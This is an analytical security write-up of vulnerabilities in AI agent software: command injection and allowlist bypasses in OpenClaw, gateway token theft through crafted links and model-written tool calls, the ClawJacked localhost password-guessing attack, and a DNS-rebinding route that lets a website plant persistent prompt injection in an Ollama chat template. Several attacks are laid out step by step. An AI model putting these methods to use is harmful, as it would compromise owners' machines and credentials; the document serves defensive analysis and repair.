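| CVE-2026-25593 | Location of a command-line program | A local client, without logging in | The gateway's machine | OpenClaw 2026.1.20 |
| CVE-2025-6514 | Address of a login page | An MCP server, or someone intercepting an unencrypted connection to it | The user's machine | mcp-remote 0.1.16 |

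CVE-2026-25157 covers two flaws in OpenClaw's macOS menu-bar app, which can connect to another machine through SSH, a standard system for running commands remotely. According to GCVE's *GHSA-Q284-4PVR-M585* (2026), the app wrote a short script that changed to the project folder on the remote machine and printed an error message if that failed. The error message included the folder's name without escaping it (marking its special characters as ordinary text), so the remote shell interpreted those characters as part of the script. Passing the command as an argument list on the Mac would not have prevented this, because SSH sends the remote command as one line of text to the shell at the other end.

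The other flaw was that the app did not check whether the remote machine's name began with a dash. SSH could therefore treat the name as an option, as with the note called `--version`, and some SSH options start a program on the local machine. The advisory puts both flaws under CWE-78, although MITRE has a separate category, CWE-88, for data that a program wrongly treats as options. An attacker had to trick the owner into using malicious connection settings, and only people who used the app's remote mode were affected. The command-line program, web gateway and phone apps did not have either flaw.

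CVE-2026-25593 involved more than one mistake. GitLab's *CVE-2026-25593* (2026) reports that a client on the same machine could change the gateway's configuration without logging in. One setting, `cliPath`, held the location of a command-line program, and the gateway later used a shell to look for that program. Kodem's *CVE-2026-25593* explains that the gateway checked the new configuration before saving it, but only against a schema, which specifies the fields and the type of value each one takes, so a string containing shell syntax was still valid.

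GitLab lists poor input validation, missing authentication and command injection as the weaknesses for this flaw. Requiring a login would have kept out a client without credentials. Removing the shell would have stopped the injection, but the client could still have pointed `cliPath` at a different program. Kodem's interim advice was to turn on authentication and avoid custom `cliPath` values.

Of OpenClaw's three CVEs, this one most clearly crosses a security boundary, because the attacker needed no credential and the command ran with the gateway's rights. A program running under another account on the same computer could have used it to reach everything the owner's account could, though a program already running under the owner's account would have gained little.

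CVE-2025-6514 shows that the problem is not specific to OpenClaw. It affected mcp-remote, which lets AI applications that can only connect to local MCP servers use remote ones. If a remote server requires a login, it sends the address of its login page, and mcp-remote opens that address in a browser. On Windows, the software package it used for this put the address into a PowerShell command, so a malicious server could send an address that PowerShell would partly interpret as a command. The user only had to connect to the server for the attack to work, and no model had to read anything.

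JFrog's *Critical RCE Vulnerability in mcp-remote* (2025) reports that the flaw gave an attacker full control over the command and its arguments on Windows. On macOS and Linux, the same package started the system's link-opening program directly, without a shell. An address could still make the machine run a program, but the attacker had much less control over the program's arguments. This is close to a controlled comparison of the word counter's two versions and suggests that removing the shell helps considerably but doesn't fully solve the problem.

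Two steps failed to stop the attack. The bridge passed the address through a standard URL parser, but a valid web address can still have a special meaning in PowerShell. The package also encoded the command before passing it to PowerShell, which decoded it before interpreting it. JFrog's *OS command injection in mcp-remote when connecting to untrusted MCP servers* (2025), the formal advisory, lists versions 0.0.5 to 0.1.15 as affected. For users who could not update, the researchers advised connecting only to trusted servers over HTTPS, which also protects against interception on a local network.

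### Filters that read the command's text

A tool that runs shell commands has to use the shell, so OpenClaw checks the text of each command against an allowlist before the shell runs it. The filter splits the text into parts, identifies the programs and compares them with the list. The shell then splits the same text under its own rules. If the filter and the shell split or interpret the text differently, the shell can run a different command from the one the filter approved.

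Shell syntax is complicated and varies between shells, so such disagreements are hard to rule out. Suwansathit and colleagues examined three flaws in the allowlist that the maintainers fixed separately between 22 and 24 February. They traced all three to the assumption that a command's text is enough to establish what it will do. One of the fixes required a new module.

The researchers recommend either using a filter that interprets a command as the shell would or running allowlisted commands from an argument list without a shell. The argument list is the better choice because the filter then checks the same arguments that the operating system receives. But it would not have stopped all three flaws, because only one depended on shell syntax. The other two depended on how particular programs handle their own arguments.

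Before version 2026.4.2, the approval check and the code that ran the command processed some environment variable names differently. An approved command could run with variables that the approval did not cover, according to OSV's *GHSA-98ch-45wp-ch47*. A program can avoid this by converting its input once and using the result for both the check and the run.

OpenClaw's documentation now reflects some of these limits. Under automatic review, when the gateway cannot tell exactly which programs a command will start, it skips the reviewing model and either asks a human or rejects the command. This is more cautious than trusting the filter, but the human sees the same command text and may also misunderstand it.

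### Containers and their settings

If an injected command stays inside a container, the damage depends on what the container can reach. Suwansathit and colleagues found that OpenClaw originally passed its sandbox settings to Docker without checking whether they weakened isolation. Of their 39 advisories about the container boundary, 2 are critical and 14 are high.

The January change that introduced the `PATH` flaw also restored a setting for mounting extra folders, which makes part of the host's file system available inside the container. One of Konyer's tests checked that OpenClaw would accept a mount of Docker's control socket, which other programs use to send Docker instructions. A process that can use this socket can make Docker start another container with access to the host's files. On a gateway with the socket mounted, an attacker who could run commands only "within the container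 context" could therefore still have reached those files.

The maintainers later added checks that block mounts of the Docker socket and sensitive system folders. The checks also prevent a container from sharing the host's network or turning off certain Docker security profiles. The change added 691 lines of code and removed only 6, which Suwansathit and colleagues see as evidence that the isolation had come from Docker's defaults rather than OpenClaw. The new checks also use a denylist, so they can recognise a system folder but cannot detect whether an owner's project folder contains a password or an access key.

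Secrets can also enter a container through an intended feature. By default, sandboxed commands do not receive the GitHub identity that OpenClaw manages, but an owner can allow it for a particular agent. Commands in that agent's container then receive the identity's access token. OpenClaw mounts the profile as read-only, so an injected command cannot change it but can still read it.

When sandboxing is off, OpenClaw has no container to run commands in. In early 2026, it ran commands addressed to the sandbox on the host instead, without asking for approval. The current version rejects such commands.

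### Which repairs help most

No single repair covers all of these flaws. The following order puts the repairs that remove the most causes first:

1. Start programs with an argument list and no shell. The system can then keep data separate from syntax without having to recognise dangerous characters. This doesn't stop a program from treating data as an option, and it doesn't protect against a changed `PATH` or other harmful variables. It is also not enough when the purpose is to run a shell command or when SSH passes text to a remote shell.

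2. Pass on only variables from an allowlist. This also excludes dangerous variables that the developers have never heard of. The values of permitted variables can still cause harm, and many commands need `PATH`.

3. Check that each value fits its purpose. A remote machine's name should not start with a dash, for example, and the address of a login page should start with `https`. Such rules catch some problems that an argument list misses, but checking only the type of a value, as the gateway did with `cliPath`, achieves little. A program also has to apply the rule on every route by which a value can enter.

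4. Quote or escape text that has to pass through a shell. This works if the programmer follows the rules of the shell that will interpret the text and remembers to do it everywhere. It is easy to miss a place, as the SSH error message shows.

5. Add regression tests. They help to keep an old flaw from returning, but they don't find new ones, and a test can even preserve a flaw if its author has misunderstood what is safe. Konyer's change included a test for the custom `PATH`, and it passed only if the value appeared in the shell text.

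## How a gateway's access token leaks

Token theft, the other recurring flaw, works because the gateway can check whether a bearer token is correct but not how the sender got it.

A client logs in by sending the token itself. If it sends the token to the wrong server, that server has a working copy it can present to the real gateway, even if the connection then fails without a reply. Encryption doesn't prevent this, because it only protects the token in transit, and the server that receives it can decrypt it. The owner is unlikely to notice, because their own copy still works.

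### Storage, web addresses and redirection

A thief can copy a token from wherever the owner's software stores it. The security company Hudson Rock found that an infostealer, malware that collects passwords and files, had copied OpenClaw's configuration from a computer. The stolen files included the gateway token, the private key that identified the owner's device, and the agent's memory files. The malware searched for sensitive file types and folder names, such as `.openclaw`, and had no special feature for OpenClaw. This is only one infection, but it suggests that ordinary malware can steal gateway tokens even if it wasn't designed to look for them.

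Software can also write a token somewhere that other people or programs can read. Before version 2026.3.7, OpenClaw's macOS app opened the Control UI with the gateway token and password in the URL's query string (the part after the question mark), according to GitLab's *GHSA-rchv-x836-w7xp* (2026). Browsers send the query string to the server and usually keep it in their history. The Control UI then copied the token into `localStorage`, browser storage that survives a restart and that any script on the same site can read.

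The fixed app leaves the password out of the dashboard address and puts the token after a `#`, as CVELogic's *OpenClaw's dashboard leaked gateway auth material via browser URL/query and localStorage* describes. Browsers don't send anything after the `#` to the server. According to OpenClaw's dashboard documentation, the page also removes the token from the address after loading.

Logs can also leak secrets. Suwansathit and colleagues mention that OpenClaw wrote Telegram bot tokens to its debug log, a kind of file people attach to bug reports.

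In redirection, an outsider changes the address to which a legitimate client sends its secret. The client then logs in to the outsider's server as usual, so the outsider doesn't need access to the owner's files, browser history or logs. Redirection resembles phishing, in which a person types a password into a fake page, except that the software supplies the secret and the owner may type nothing.

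### CVE-2026-25253 step by step

The Control UI could connect to a gateway other than the one that served the page. OpenClaw's early documentation presents this as a convenience for developers, who might run the page on their own machine while the gateway runs elsewhere. They could put the gateway's address in a link's `gatewayUrl` parameter. The page saved the address and removed it from the address bar.

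Anyone who had logged in to the Control UI was at risk, because their browser then had the token in storage. The leak took four steps:

1. The owner clicks a crafted link, or visits a website that sends the browser to one. The link opens the owner's own Control UI but names an outsider's server as the gateway.
2. The Control UI reads the address from the link and saves it in its settings.
3. The page connects to the saved address as soon as it loads.
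4. The page sends its normal login message, which contains the stored token, and the outsider's server receives it.

The security company depthfirst found the code for these operations in three source files and considered each operation safe in isolation (*1-Click RCE To Steal Your OpenClaw Data and Keys*, 2026). Many web pages accept a setting from a link, a dashboard that connects when it loads saves its owner a click, and a client has to send its token to log in.

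The flaw came from how the files worked together. The connecting code used whatever address was in the settings, which was reasonable as long as only the owner could set it. But the code that read the link let other people set it too, and neither part checked whether the owner had agreed to send the token to that address. Someone reviewing any one of the files would have had little reason to object. An automated scan found the flaw by following the address from file to file, but someone else reported it independently, so it was not especially obscure.

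SonicWall reports that the login message also contained the device's identifier and public key. The token was the valuable part, because an outsider would also need the private key to sign as the device. The flaw also affected gateways that listened only on localhost, because the owner's browser made the connection.

Since version 2026.1.29, the owner has had to confirm a new gateway address in the Control UI, according to OSV's *GHSA-g8p2-7wf7-98mq* (2026). This puts a check between the second and third steps, but an owner who clicked a link expecting to see their dashboard may well approve an unfamiliar address to get there.

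A later change should reduce the harm from that mistake. OpenClaw's Control UI now ties the saved token to one browser tab and one gateway origin (scheme, host and port), so a page that connects to a new address should have no saved token to send.

MITRE's *Incorrect Resource Transfer Between Spheres* defines the category for this flaw, CWE-669, as covering software that wrongly moves a resource or behaviour between "spheres" and so gives someone unintended control over it. A control sphere is the set of resources and behaviours available to one actor or group, according to Y-Security's *CWE-669*. Here the owner's Control UI and gateway are in one sphere and the outsider's server is in another. The category fits both transfers, of the address in from the outsider's sphere and of the token out to it. But it is very broad, and the label is little help to a developer deciding what to repair.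 MITRE's *CWE-669* recommends using it only in limited situations and after careful review.

### A tool call that named the gateway

The agent has tools that contact the gateway, and before version 2026.2.14 a tool call could supply its own `gatewayUrl`. The code trimmed spaces from the address and then used it. Suwansathit and colleagues explain that the client sends its credentials while setting up the connection, so an attacker only had to trigger one connection attempt to a server they controlled.

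Since the model writes the tool calls, an email or web page that manipulated the model could have supplied the address. The January fix would not have helped, because it put the confirmation in the Control UI, which this connection did not go through.

The developers gave the agent's tools an allowlist of addresses, which the patched code builds from the gateway's own configuration. The list contains the localhost addresses with the configured port and the address of a remote gateway, if the owner has set one. The code converts each address to a standard form, so that different spellings of the same address match, and refuses to connect to any other address. In a related fix, the code for outgoing messages ignores an address supplied through the affected routes and uses the configured one.

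The maintainers describe a milder problem than the researchers do. OSV's *GHSA-g6q9-8fvw-f7rf* (2026), a copy of their advisory, covers unwanted outbound connections and some probing of the local network but doesn't mention the token. It also describes the risk in typical setups as limited to authenticated operators, trusted automation and installations that expose tool calls to other people.

The researchers' account is more convincing because the advisory rates the harm to confidentiality as high, which fits a lost credential better than a failed connection. A trusted operator's agent can also make a call that a stranger wrote. An attacker still had to get the model to use this tool with this setting, which is less certain than getting somebody to click a link.

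The allowlist did not prevent every leak. In July, GitLab's *GHSA-grc3-2j34-p6gm* (2026) reported that a function for forwarding message actions could send the gateway's credentials to a localhost address chosen by the model. This flaw was harder to exploit because an attacker would have needed a program listening on the same machine to collect the credentials. The maintainers had already fixed it in version 2026.5.2.

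### Addresses from the local network

OpenClaw's apps can look for a gateway through network discovery, in which the gateway broadcasts its address to nearby devices. These broadcasts carry no proof of who sent them, so anyone on the same network can advertise a false gateway.

Before version 2026.2.14, the iPhone and Mac apps used the broadcasts to build the address they connected to, according to AISLE's *CVE-2026-26327*. The iPhone and Android apps also let a broadcast replace a saved, or "pinned", certificate fingerprint. A client saves this fingerprint to recognise the real server later, so it offers no protection if an impostor can replace it. The phone apps were still alpha versions that few people had.

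The command-line tool had a similar flaw when it set up a connection to a remote gateway. It saved a discovered address without asking the owner and could then send future credentials there (OSV, *GHSA-3cw3-5vxw-g2h3*, 2026). In version 2026.3.28, the tool asks the owner before saving the address.

VulnCheck's *Arbitrary DNS Authority Acceptance and Credential Exfiltration via Wide-Area Discovery* describes another discovery flaw, fixed in a later version, 2026.3.31. It let another machine on the owner's tailnet, a private network built with Tailscale, steer the search for a gateway. Attackers had to be on the owner's network to exploit any of these discovery flaws, unlike attacks that start with a link, which anyone on the internet can send.

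### The same flaw in Claude Code

Claude Code reads a settings file from the project it opens. Before version 2.0.65, this file could set `ANTHROPIC_BASE_URL`, the address to which Claude Code sends model requests. Claude Code sent requests to that address before asking the user whether to trust the project, according to NVD's *CVE-2026-21852 Detail*. A malicious project could therefore direct the requests to another server, "potentially leaking the user's API keys". The user only had to start Claude Code in the project's folder, according to GitLab's *CVE-2026-21852* (2026).

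*Caught in the Hook* (Donenfeld and Vanunu, 2026) describes the fix, which holds back all requests to the model until the user accepts the trust prompt. Donenfeld and Vanunu reported the flaw to Anthropic on 28 October 2025. Anthropic fixed it two months later and published the CVE on 21 January 2026.

OpenClaw's Control UI and Claude Code both sent a secret to an address supplied by an outsider without the user's agreement. The Control UI had no confirmation prompt, while Claude Code had one but sent the key before the user could answer. With Anthropic's fix, Claude Code sends the key only after the user has answered. A project that the user has accepted can presumably still choose the address, though, and asking whether the user trusts a folder is vaguer than asking whether the program may send the user's key to a particular server.

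The harm is smaller in Claude Code because the secret is an API key, which gives access to an Anthropic account, not to the user's machine. The CVSS scores listed by GitLab reflect this, at 6.3 for the Claude Code flaw and 8.8 for the Control UI leak. Both flaws are rated the same for how the attack works. The scores differ only because the Claude Code flaw's impact on confidentiality, integrity and availability is rated low instead of high.

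VulnCheck's *MiniMax API Host Override via Workspace dotenv* describes how, from OpenClaw version 2026.4.5 until 2026.4.20, a `.env` file in the agent's workspace could change the address for requests to MiniMax, a model provider, and so expose the owner's MiniMax API key. The security company Corgea reports that the maintainers blocked the variable that set this address and stopped using environment variables to choose it. According to Corgea, version 2026.4.22 also stopped workspace files from setting service addresses for several chat connectors, or any variable whose name identifies it as a base URL or API host.

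The advisories file these flaws under many different categories, so a search by category would not show how often redirection recurs:

| Source of the address | Secret at risk | CWE category | Fixed in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Link to the Control UI | Gateway token | 669 or 668 | OpenClaw 2026.1.29 |
| Tool call | Gateway token | 918 | OpenClaw 2026.2.14 |
| Gateway discovered during remote set-up | Gateway credentials | 287 and 862 | OpenClaw 2026.3.28 |
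| Machine on the owner's tailnet | Operator credentials | 346 | OpenClaw 2026.3.31 |
| `.env` file in the workspace | MiniMax API key | 441 | OpenClaw 2026.4.20 |
| Message details written by the model | Gateway credentials | 522 | OpenClaw 2026.5.2 |
| Settings file in a project | Anthropic API key | 522 | Claude Code 2.0.65 |

### What each remedy prevents

A remedy that stops redirection may do nothing about a token that malware has copied from a disk:

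| Remedy | Redirection | Leak into a log or web address | Theft from storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed destinations | Stops it if outsiders cannot change the list | No effect | No effect |
| User confirmation | Stops it if the user refuses | No effect | No effect |
| Tokens valid for one server only | Stops it if the client gets a separate token for each address | Token still works at its own server | Token still works at its own server |
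| Short lifetimes | Little effect if the thief acts at once | Makes old records useless | Helps if the thief is slow and cannot renew the token |
| Signed device key in place of a token | Gives the wrong server no reusable secret | The login message contains no secret to leak | No effect if the thief copies the key |

Fixed destinations are the best default for a client that rarely needs a new gateway, such as one of the agent's tools. Suwansathit and colleagues recommend checking the address against a list before every WebSocket connection. This check is less practical for an app meant to find new gateways.

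A client that connects over a network should also check the server's certificate, because the wrong machine could answer at a listed address. OpenClaw's *Gateway protocol auth* describes one situation in which OpenClaw does this. If the gateway rejects a client's token, the client may retry with a saved one, but only over localhost or an encrypted connection with a pinned certificate.

Asking the user to confirm a new address makes sense when the address could be legitimate. Someone has to be present and able to recognise the right address, so confirmation does little for an agent that works overnight. The program also has to show the prompt. In a separate Claude Code flaw, a project's settings could make the program skip its trust prompt, according to OSV's *GHSA-mmgp-wc2j-qcv7*.

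A token can also specify its audience, the one server that should accept it. Anthropic's *Connect a gateway* describes a different kind of gateway, a server that a company registers for its Claude agents to call. There, the token's audience is the gateway's address.

Restricting a token to one audience, the server it is meant for, doesn't by itself stop redirection. If a client sends an impostor a token issued for the real gateway, the impostor can forward it to the real gateway, which will accept it because the audience matches. To prevent this, the client has to request a token for the address it is about to contact. A redirected client would then get either no token or one issued for the impostor, which the real gateway would reject. This requires a separate service to issue the tokens, which is a lot to set up for a program on one person's laptop.

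Short token lifetimes help most when time passes between the leak and the theft, as with a token left in an old log or backup. They would have done little against CVE-2026-25253, because depthfirst's demonstration used the token within milliseconds.

OpenClaw has a limited version of this remedy. If the gateway starts in token mode without a configured token, it generates one for that run and doesn't write it to the configuration file, so malware that copies the file would not get the token. The owner can't look it up either, so a browser without it can't log in. The documented fix for this is to set a permanent token.

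A device key avoids sending a reusable secret. The device keeps a private key and gives the gateway the matching public key. At each login, the gateway sends a new random number, the device signs it with the private key, and the gateway checks the signature with the public key. If the device connects to the wrong server, that server cannot reuse the signature it receives to answer a different number. It could still try to relay a number from the real gateway while the device is connected, so a careful design also includes the server's address in the signed data or checks the server's certificate.

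OpenClaw's clients already sign such a number, and the private key "never crosses the wire", according to OpenClaw's *Network exposure*. But most still send a token or password as well. The gateway's HTTP interface accepts the shared token without a device signature and gives whoever presents it full operator access. Corgea's *Control UI locality spoofing could mint a durable admin device token* also describes a flaw in device approval. In some shared-network installations, a caller who could already reach the pairing process could pretend to be local and obtain lasting administrator access.

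A device key is the strongest protection against redirection, but it does not protect against malware on the computer. The infostealer that Hudson Rock found took the private key along with the token. Keeping the key in a security chip that never releases it would prevent copying, though malware could still use the chip to sign logins while it remained on the machine.

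## Why listening only on localhost does not keep websites out

An outsider with a stolen token still has to reach the gateway, which in OpenClaw listens only on localhost by default. Developers of local servers often treat this as a reason to leave out other protections. Their argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Only programs on the owner's computer can reach localhost.
2. The owner trusts the programs on that computer.
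3. A server that listens only on localhost therefore needs few checks of its own.

The second premise is fairly sensible, because a program running under the owner's account can usually read the gateway's configuration file, so a password would hardly slow it down. The conclusion is also convenient, because the command-line tool, the desktop app and the Control UI all connect over localhost, and few owners want to approve each one. Oasis Security's *OpenClaw Vulnerability* (2026) reports that OpenClaw's developers followed this reasoning and relaxed several of the gateway's security checks for local connections.

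The owner trusts the browser, which is a program on their own computer, but it runs code written by strangers. Nearly every web page contains JavaScript, which can make the browser open a connection to another address, including 127.0.0.1. That connection reaches the gateway from the local machine, just as the Control UI's does, so the gateway cannot tell from the network address whether a website's code requested it.

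### What browsers block and what they allow

Browsers enforce a same-origin policy, under which a script from one origin cannot read data from another. `https://recipes.example` and `http://localhost:18789` are different origins because they differ in scheme, host and port. If a script on the recipe site requests a page from the gateway, the browser may send the request, but it withholds the reply from the script unless the gateway's response permits that site to read it. Servers grant this permission through cross-origin resource sharing (CORS).

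The browser's same-origin policy is better at stopping a website from reading replies than at stopping it from sending requests. That is enough when the danger is that a site will read someone's mail, but not when the request itself causes the harm.

WebSockets have even less protection. A WebSocket starts as an ordinary web request to switch to a two-way connection. If the server accepts the request, a script from any site can send messages and read the answers. As depthfirst explains, browsers let the server decide which origins to accept.

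The browser does give the server the information it needs. It adds an `Origin` header to the opening request, and the page's script cannot change it:

```
Origin: http://localhost:18789       (the gateway's own Control UI)
Origin: https://recipes.example      (an unrelated website)
```

A careful server compares the Origin header with a short list of permitted origins before it accepts the connection. This check can exclude websites, but programs other than browsers can omit the header or set it to any value, so the server also needs to require a credential.

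Without the origin check, a server is open to cross-site WebSocket hijacking. In this attack, a page on one site uses the visitor's browser to open a WebSocket to another server, which accepts the connection as the visitor's own. In the classic version, the browser automatically attaches the visitor's login cookie. OpenClaw's gateway instead requires a token or password in the first message, so a hostile page also had to supply one of those.

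In January, a depthfirst researcher used a token stolen through CVE-2026-25253 to connect from a website to an OpenClaw gateway on localhost. The researcher found that the gateway did not check the `Origin` header, so a script on any site could present the stolen token. The script ran in the owner's browser, which could reach the gateway even though an outsider could not reach it directly. The fix for the token leak made tokens harder to steal, but a month later websites could still connect to the gateway.

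### ClawJacked

The flaw known as ClawJacked, which Oasis Security published on 26 February 2026, let a website into the gateway without stealing anything. It affected gateways that used a password. The owner only had to visit a hostile page, and the rest of the attack happened in the background:

1. A script on the page opens a WebSocket to the gateway on localhost.
2. The script tries one password after another until the gateway accepts one.
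3. It registers itself as a new device, which the gateway approves without asking the owner.
4. It now has an administrator's connection.

The gateway limited failed logins but exempted localhost. Oasis Security found that it did not count, slow or log wrong guesses from there, and the researchers' script made hundreds of guesses a second from inside a browser. The exemption was meant to keep owners from being locked out of their own command-line tool.

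The other protection was device pairing, but the gateway automatically approved new devices that connected from localhost. A page with the right password could therefore register as a new device and pass both checks. The researchers demonstrated the whole attack from an unrelated website and exchanged messages with the owner's agent without anything appearing on the owner's screen.

OpenClaw's maintainers rated the flaw high and released a fix within 24 hours.

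The project's advisory for ClawJacked is GHSA-jmmg-jqc7-5qf4. According to GitLab's *GHSA-jmmg-jqc7-5qf4* (2026), the flaw affects every version before 2026.2.25, which contains the fix. ClawJacked's CVE number is almost certainly CVE-2026-32025, because OSV's *CVE-2026-32025* (2026) describes the same attack with the same fixed version. Many reports instead use CVE-2026-25253, which belongs to the token leak.

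Confusing the token leak, CVE-2026-25253, with the password-guessing attack, ClawJacked, could leave an owner exposed. An owner who read that version 2026.1.29 fixed CVE-2026-25253 might stop there and remain open to password guessing. Owners should also replace the token after the leak, whereas ClawJacked is a reason to replace a weak password.

The severity scores also differ, with GitLab listing 4.7 (medium) and OSV listing 7.5 (high). The lower score is based on an attacker who already has some access to the machine, needs no action from anyone else and learns nothing confidential. That conflicts with the advisory's text, in which the attacker has to get the user to open a malicious page, and with Oasis Security's finding that the page could read logs and configuration.

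OSV's score fits the attack better. It uses the same metric values as the token leak's 8.8 score, except that OSV rates attack complexity as high instead of low. This is reasonable because the attacker has to guess a password.

### How long guessing takes

How much ClawJacked mattered to a particular owner depended almost entirely on the password. Suppose a page makes 300 guesses a second, a rate consistent with the "hundreds" that the researchers measured. The time to try every possibility is the number of possibilities divided by 300:

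| Secret | Possibilities | Time to try them all |
|---|---|---|
| Word from a list of common passwords | 10,000 | 33 seconds |
| Six random digits | 1,000,000 | 56 minutes |
| Six random lowercase letters | 26⁶, or about 309 million | 12 days |
| Eight random lowercase letters | 26⁸, or about 209 billion | 22 years |
| Random 256-bit token | 2²⁵⁶, or about 1.2 × 10⁷⁷ | 1.2 × 10⁶⁷ years |

Eight lowercase letters have 208,827,064,576 possible combinations. At 300 guesses per second, trying them all would take about 22 years, and a guesser would succeed after 11 years on average. The script stops when the owner closes the page, so the guessing has to finish while the page is open. A visit could plausibly last 33 seconds, and a tab left in the background could plausibly stay open for 56 minutes, but not for 12 days.

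A faster guessing rate matters most for the entries in the middle of the table. At 3,000 guesses a second, the eight letters would take about two years to guess, while guessing the token would still be infeasible.

Oasis Security writes that a human-chosen password "doesn't stand a chance". This is true of the passwords people usually choose, which tend to be words, names or slight variations on them, but not of a password someone picks at random, even a fairly short one. The researchers open by claiming that any website could take over a developer's agent, but the advisory more carefully calls the flaw "serious, but conditional", because the attacker has to guess the password.

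OpenClaw generates a token during setup by default, so an owner who accepted that default was at little risk from guessing. The documentation suggests generating a secret with a command that produces 32 random bytes (256 bits). OpenClaw's security audit also warns about any token or password shorter than 24 characters. This warning is useful, but a long password isn't necessarily random, and a well-known song lyric could pass the check while also appearing on an attacker's list of guesses.

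### The current rules for local logins

The gateway now treats a browser on the same machine differently from other local programs. Under the rules in OpenClaw's *Rate limiting*, the gateway locks a source out for five minutes after ten wrong credentials within 60 seconds. Localhost is exempt by default, but the exemption never applies to a WebSocket connection that carries a browser's `Origin` header, and owners cannot change that. Even without the lockout, trying the 10,000-word list at ten guesses a minute would take nearly 17 hours instead of 33 seconds.

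For browser connections over localhost, the gateway counts failed authentication attempts separately for each page's origin, so a hostile site that uses up its allowance does not lock the owner out of the Control UI. However, the gateway does not limit the total number of guesses from the browser across all origins. It also keeps the counts in memory, so restarting it clears them. These weaknesses are tolerable if the secret is random, but less so if it is a common word.

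The gateway is more lenient with other local programs, which it never locks out. After repeated failures, it only delays its replies. OpenClaw acknowledges that this does not stop a program that can open many connections at once, because the gateway compares the credential before it delays the reply. A separate rule allows at most 128 unauthenticated connections at a time from one address, including localhost, which limits simultaneous attempts but not the total.

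Automatic pairing also remains for direct localhost connections, though not for connections that arrive through the machine's address on a local network or tailnet.

OpenClaw's developers have given up the second premise for web pages but kept it for everything else. Their documentation calls the ability to reach localhost "a trust boundary in its own right". This is a fair position on a laptop with one account because, as noted, a hostile program can probably read the token from a file. It is weaker on a computer with several accounts, where another user's program can reach localhost but can't read the owner's files.

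### Claude Code's editor extensions

Before OpenClaw, the extensions that connect Claude Code to code editors such as Visual Studio Code had a similar flaw, CVE-2025-52882, which Anthropic fixed in June 2025. According to Datadog Security Labs' *CVE-2025-52882* (2025), each extension started a WebSocket server on localhost that required no login, so any website the developer visited could connect and use the extension's tools.

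The extension used a port that varied, but this gave little protection. A website had to find the port first, and a script making 300 attempts a second would get through all 65,535 usable port numbers in under four minutes.

A website could read files and see what the developer had open. Datadog Security Labs also lists running code in Jupyter notebooks, documents that mix text with runnable code. According to the advisory's description in Tenable's *CVE-2025-52882*, however, code execution required the developer to have a notebook open and accept a malicious prompt. Reading arbitrary files was serious by itself, since developers often keep passwords and cloud credentials in them.

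Version 1.0.24 of the Visual Studio Code extension added an authentication token. The extension writes the token to a local file, and the Claude Code program reads it from there and presents it when connecting. A website cannot normally read that file, so it cannot log in.

This is a good repair because it tests whether the client is a trusted local program, which was only an assumption in the original argument. A program that knows the token can read the owner's files, and that is a much better sign of trust than the address 127.0.0.1. The repair does not stop malware running under the owner's account, but the first version didn't either.

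### MCP Inspector

MCP Inspector, Anthropic's tool for testing MCP servers, consists of a page that runs in the browser and a proxy that starts MCP servers for the developer. The proxy ran the program named in a request, with the arguments given there. According to GitLab's *CVE-2025-49596* (2025), versions before 0.14.1 required no authentication between the page and the proxy.

Tenable found that the proxy listened on all of the computer's network interfaces, not only on localhost. Anyone on the same network could therefore send it a command directly, without going through a browser.

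A website could also reach the proxy. The proxy used ordinary web requests, which are subject to the same-origin policy, but its CORS settings allowed every origin. In *Critical RCE Vulnerability in Anthropic MCP Inspector*, Lumelsky (2025) classifies the attack as cross-site request forgery, in which a page makes the visitor's browser send a request that the server acts on. The page does not need to read the reply, because the command has already run.

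Lumelsky also describes a route through the address 0.0.0.0. Programs use it to mean "every network connection on this machine", but some browsers treated a request to it as a request to the local computer and did not apply their usual restrictions. The flaw was 19 years old and still unfixed in Chromium and Firefox in June 2025. Fixing it would not have protected MCP Inspector from Tenable's attack, which used 127.0.0.1.

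Anthropic received the first report on 26 March 2025 and released the fix on 13 June. The new version requires a random token for each session, listens only on localhost and accepts only local origins. Each change addresses a different weakness, but the token gives the most protection because it also works against callers that are not browsers.

The fixed version of MCP Inspector prints a link with the token in its query string. OpenClaw's macOS app later had to be fixed because it opened the Control UI with the same kind of link. These links can leave the token in browser history, which is a poor place for a secret, although the risk is smaller in MCP Inspector if its token lasts only for one session.

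### DNS rebinding and NVIDIA's NemoClaw

An origin check has its own weak point: an origin contains the name of a host but not its network address. Browsers find the address through the Domain Name System (DNS), and whoever owns a name can change the address it leads to. In DNS rebinding, an attacker uses this to make a website's name lead to the visitor's own computer:

1. The visitor opens `http://page.example:11434`. The name leads to the attacker's server, which supplies a page with a script.
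2. The attacker changes the DNS record for `page.example` to 127.0.0.1.
3. The script requests more data from `page.example:11434`. The browser looks up the name again and connects to the visitor's computer.
4. The scheme, host and port have not changed, so the browser treats the reply as coming from the same site and lets the script read it.

A local server can detect this attack by checking the `Host` header, which contains the name the browser was trying to reach. For a request meant for the local machine, that name should be `localhost` or something similar, not `page.example`. Requiring a token also stops the attack, because the page has no access to it.

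Comparing the `Origin` and `Host` headers does not help, because both contain the attacker's domain name, so they match. OpenClaw can optionally rely on the `Host` header when it checks origins, and the setting that enables this has "dangerously" in its name.

Doussot (2024) reported in *Technical Advisory* that DNS rebinding gave websites access to the interface of Ollama, a popular program for running models on one's own hardware. Version 0.1.29 fixed the flaw. Ollama still requires no login and relies on an origin check and a `Host` check to keep websites out.

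NVIDIA's NemoClaw accidentally turned off one of those checks. NemoClaw runs OpenClaw inside a sandbox and can use Ollama to supply the model. *Drive-By Agent Hijacking* (Itach and Luz, 2026) explains that the sandbox runs in a Docker container, which cannot reach a program that listens only on the host's localhost. NemoClaw therefore started Ollama on 0.0.0.0, which made it listen on every network interface.

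Ollama skips its `Host` check when it is not listening on localhost. The remaining check accepted any request whose origin matched its host, and an attacker can make the two match through DNS rebinding. A website could then use the whole interface without a credential. Any device on the local network could do the same without rebinding. During installation, NemoClaw printed "Using Ollama on localhost:11434", which was true but could easily lead an owner to think that nothing else could connect.

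The worst effect of the flaw, CVE-2026-65105, was on the model's chat template, which Ollama uses to turn a conversation into the text that the model reads. Itach and Luz showed that a website could rewrite the template to add the attacker's text to every system prompt, the standing instructions that an agent sends to its model. The flaw involves neither command injection nor a stolen token.

OpenClaw sends its own system prompt, which replaces the one stored with the model, so altering the stored prompt would not have affected the agent. Altering the template did affect it, because Ollama applies the template afterwards. The altered template creates a prompt injection that persists across conversations and does not appear in anything the agent sends. NemoClaw's sandbox still limits what the agent can do to the host, but not what it does with the accounts and tools its owner has given it.

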